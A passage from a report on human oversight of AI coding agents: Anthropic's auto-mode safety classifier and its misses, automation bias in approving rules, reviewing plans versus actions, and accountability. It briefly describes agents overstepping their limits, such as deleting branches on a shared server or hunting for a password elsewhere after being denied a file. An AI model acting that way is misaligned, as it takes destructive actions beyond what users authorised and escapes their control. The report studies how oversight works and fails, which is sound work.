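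In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

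Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This is consistent with the tester study, which measured what people do when prompts interrupt other work. A database administrator who sets aside ten minutes to examine one deletion might do much better, but the study didn't test this.

### Administrators and machine-written rules

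An administrator who approves a learned policy usually has more time than a developer at a prompt, but the rules are harder to understand. In *SoK* (2023), Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, who later developed RAGent, reviewed 49 publications on tools for writing access rules. They warn that an administrator, like the translation software described earlier, may drop a condition because the tool has no field for it. They also describe how someone at Microsoft meant to share one set of files but gave the public full access to an entire storage account. This exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and private messages.

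The effects of a rule change beyond the rule itself are especially hard to see. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) draws on interviews with security experts and network staff at three universities and on 100 help-desk requests. It notes that in role-based and attribute-based systems, changing one rule can silently affect any number of people and resources. Requests can also be unclear without context. For example, "our gitlab" means a different code server depending on who asks. An administrator who reads only the new rule may not be able to tell whether it covers the right server.

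Software that proposes rules also introduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. A manager who wrongly approves payroll access for all 20 database administrators because the system proposed it makes an error of commission. If the system marks three of 12 rule changes as risky and the manager reviews only those three, missing a bad rule among the others is an error of omission.

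*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. On an approval screen, accepting a rule usually takes one click, while correcting it means finding out who needs access. Designers could make correction easier by letting the reviewer remove names from the list of people who would gain access.

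However, people don't always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), American military cadets and members of the public made their own identification before seeing a recommendation. When the two conflicted, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. In access control, a reviewer who did the same could refuse a good rule and leave staff locked out. But unlike these participants, a manager reading a proposed rule may have no answer in mind beforehand.

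*Trusting the Tool* lists methods for reducing over-reliance, including asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. For the payroll rule, the system could first ask the manager to name everyone who should be able to restore the database. If she named five people, a proposal covering 20 would immediately look wrong. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a monthly review better than a prompt every ten seconds. The experiment by Shen and colleagues described earlier suggests that administrators do much better when they can see what a change would affect.

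### Plans, rules and limits instead of actions

If people review single actions badly, it seems natural to have them review plans, rules and limits instead. Users rejected 39% of plans, which offers some support for this approach because they evidently read many plans closely enough to want something different.

Developers may reject an agent's plan because it uses the wrong software library or changes too many files. These are preferences about the work, so rejecting a plan doesn't show that a developer would notice a dangerous step. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for interrupting an agent fit this explanation. They most often said that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can also leave out the dangerous detail. "Clean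 up old branches" sounds harmless, but in one of Anthropic's examples the agent took it to include branches on the shared server and tried to delete them.

A fair test would be to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many reviewers catch it. The tester study did this with commands, but Anthropic reports no such test for plans.

The evidence on rules is also mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the simulated-day experiment described earlier, the 35 participants who set their own rules blocked 40% of the actions that went too far, while those who approved every action one by one blocked 60%. But the first group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision to a prompt.

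Rules that gave a definite answer, instead of leaving the decision to a prompt, covered 46 of the excessive actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). The same participants refused only 33% of the excessive actions they were prompted about. This difference doesn't prove that firm rules work better, because people who choose "never" may simply be more cautious. Participants also had to choose their rules without knowing what would come up later. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every excessive action in that category and nothing the task needed, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

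People are also unreliable at writing rules and limits. Claude Code users write very broad allow rules, and most of the hand-written prohibitions that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati examined refused access that other rules granted. But software can help people check a rule before it takes effect, by listing everyone who would gain access or replaying the rule on old requests. The reviewer can also spend a day on a rule, whereas an agent's request to run a command usually gets a few seconds of attention.

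That supports moving review to rules and limits better than the plan-rejection figure does. Some individual actions still deserve a person's attention, especially irreversible ones. Fewer prompts would help, and Progent needs approval for only 6% of policy updates. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so the remaining prompts also have to show what will happen. Salerno and colleagues suggest stating whether the user can reverse an action and letting a refusal cover a whole approach. If a refusal covered only one action, an agent denied access to a password file could look for the password elsewhere.

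### Who is accountable

If auto mode's classifier lets an agent delete a customer database, the people who arranged for it to decide remain accountable. Anthropic designed the classifier, wrote its default rules and made it the default. The customer's administrators are responsible for whether auto mode suits their systems, because they can add rules, choose another default or turn it off. The user is responsible for the instructions and for any allow rules he created. How a court would divide liability among them depends on the contracts and local law.

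The change of default makes it less clear how responsible the user is. Someone who reads about auto mode and turns it on has knowingly handed over some decisions, but someone who dismisses a notice and keeps working may not realise that commands now run without his approval. In that case, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the default, whether the vendor or an employer.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't automatically solve this. A developer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day may take the blame for a command she had no realistic chance of assessing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so making reviewers clearly responsible might improve their reviews, but they would still need enough time and information, and the authority to refuse.

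Accountability also requires a record of who or what made each decision. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit agents' actions, while 57.9% of those Salerno and colleagues asked wanted persistent information or audit logs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control. If the customer database disappears and there is no log, the company may be unable to tell whether the user's own rule allowed the command, the administrators forgot to prohibit it, or the classifier misjudged what the user had authorised.
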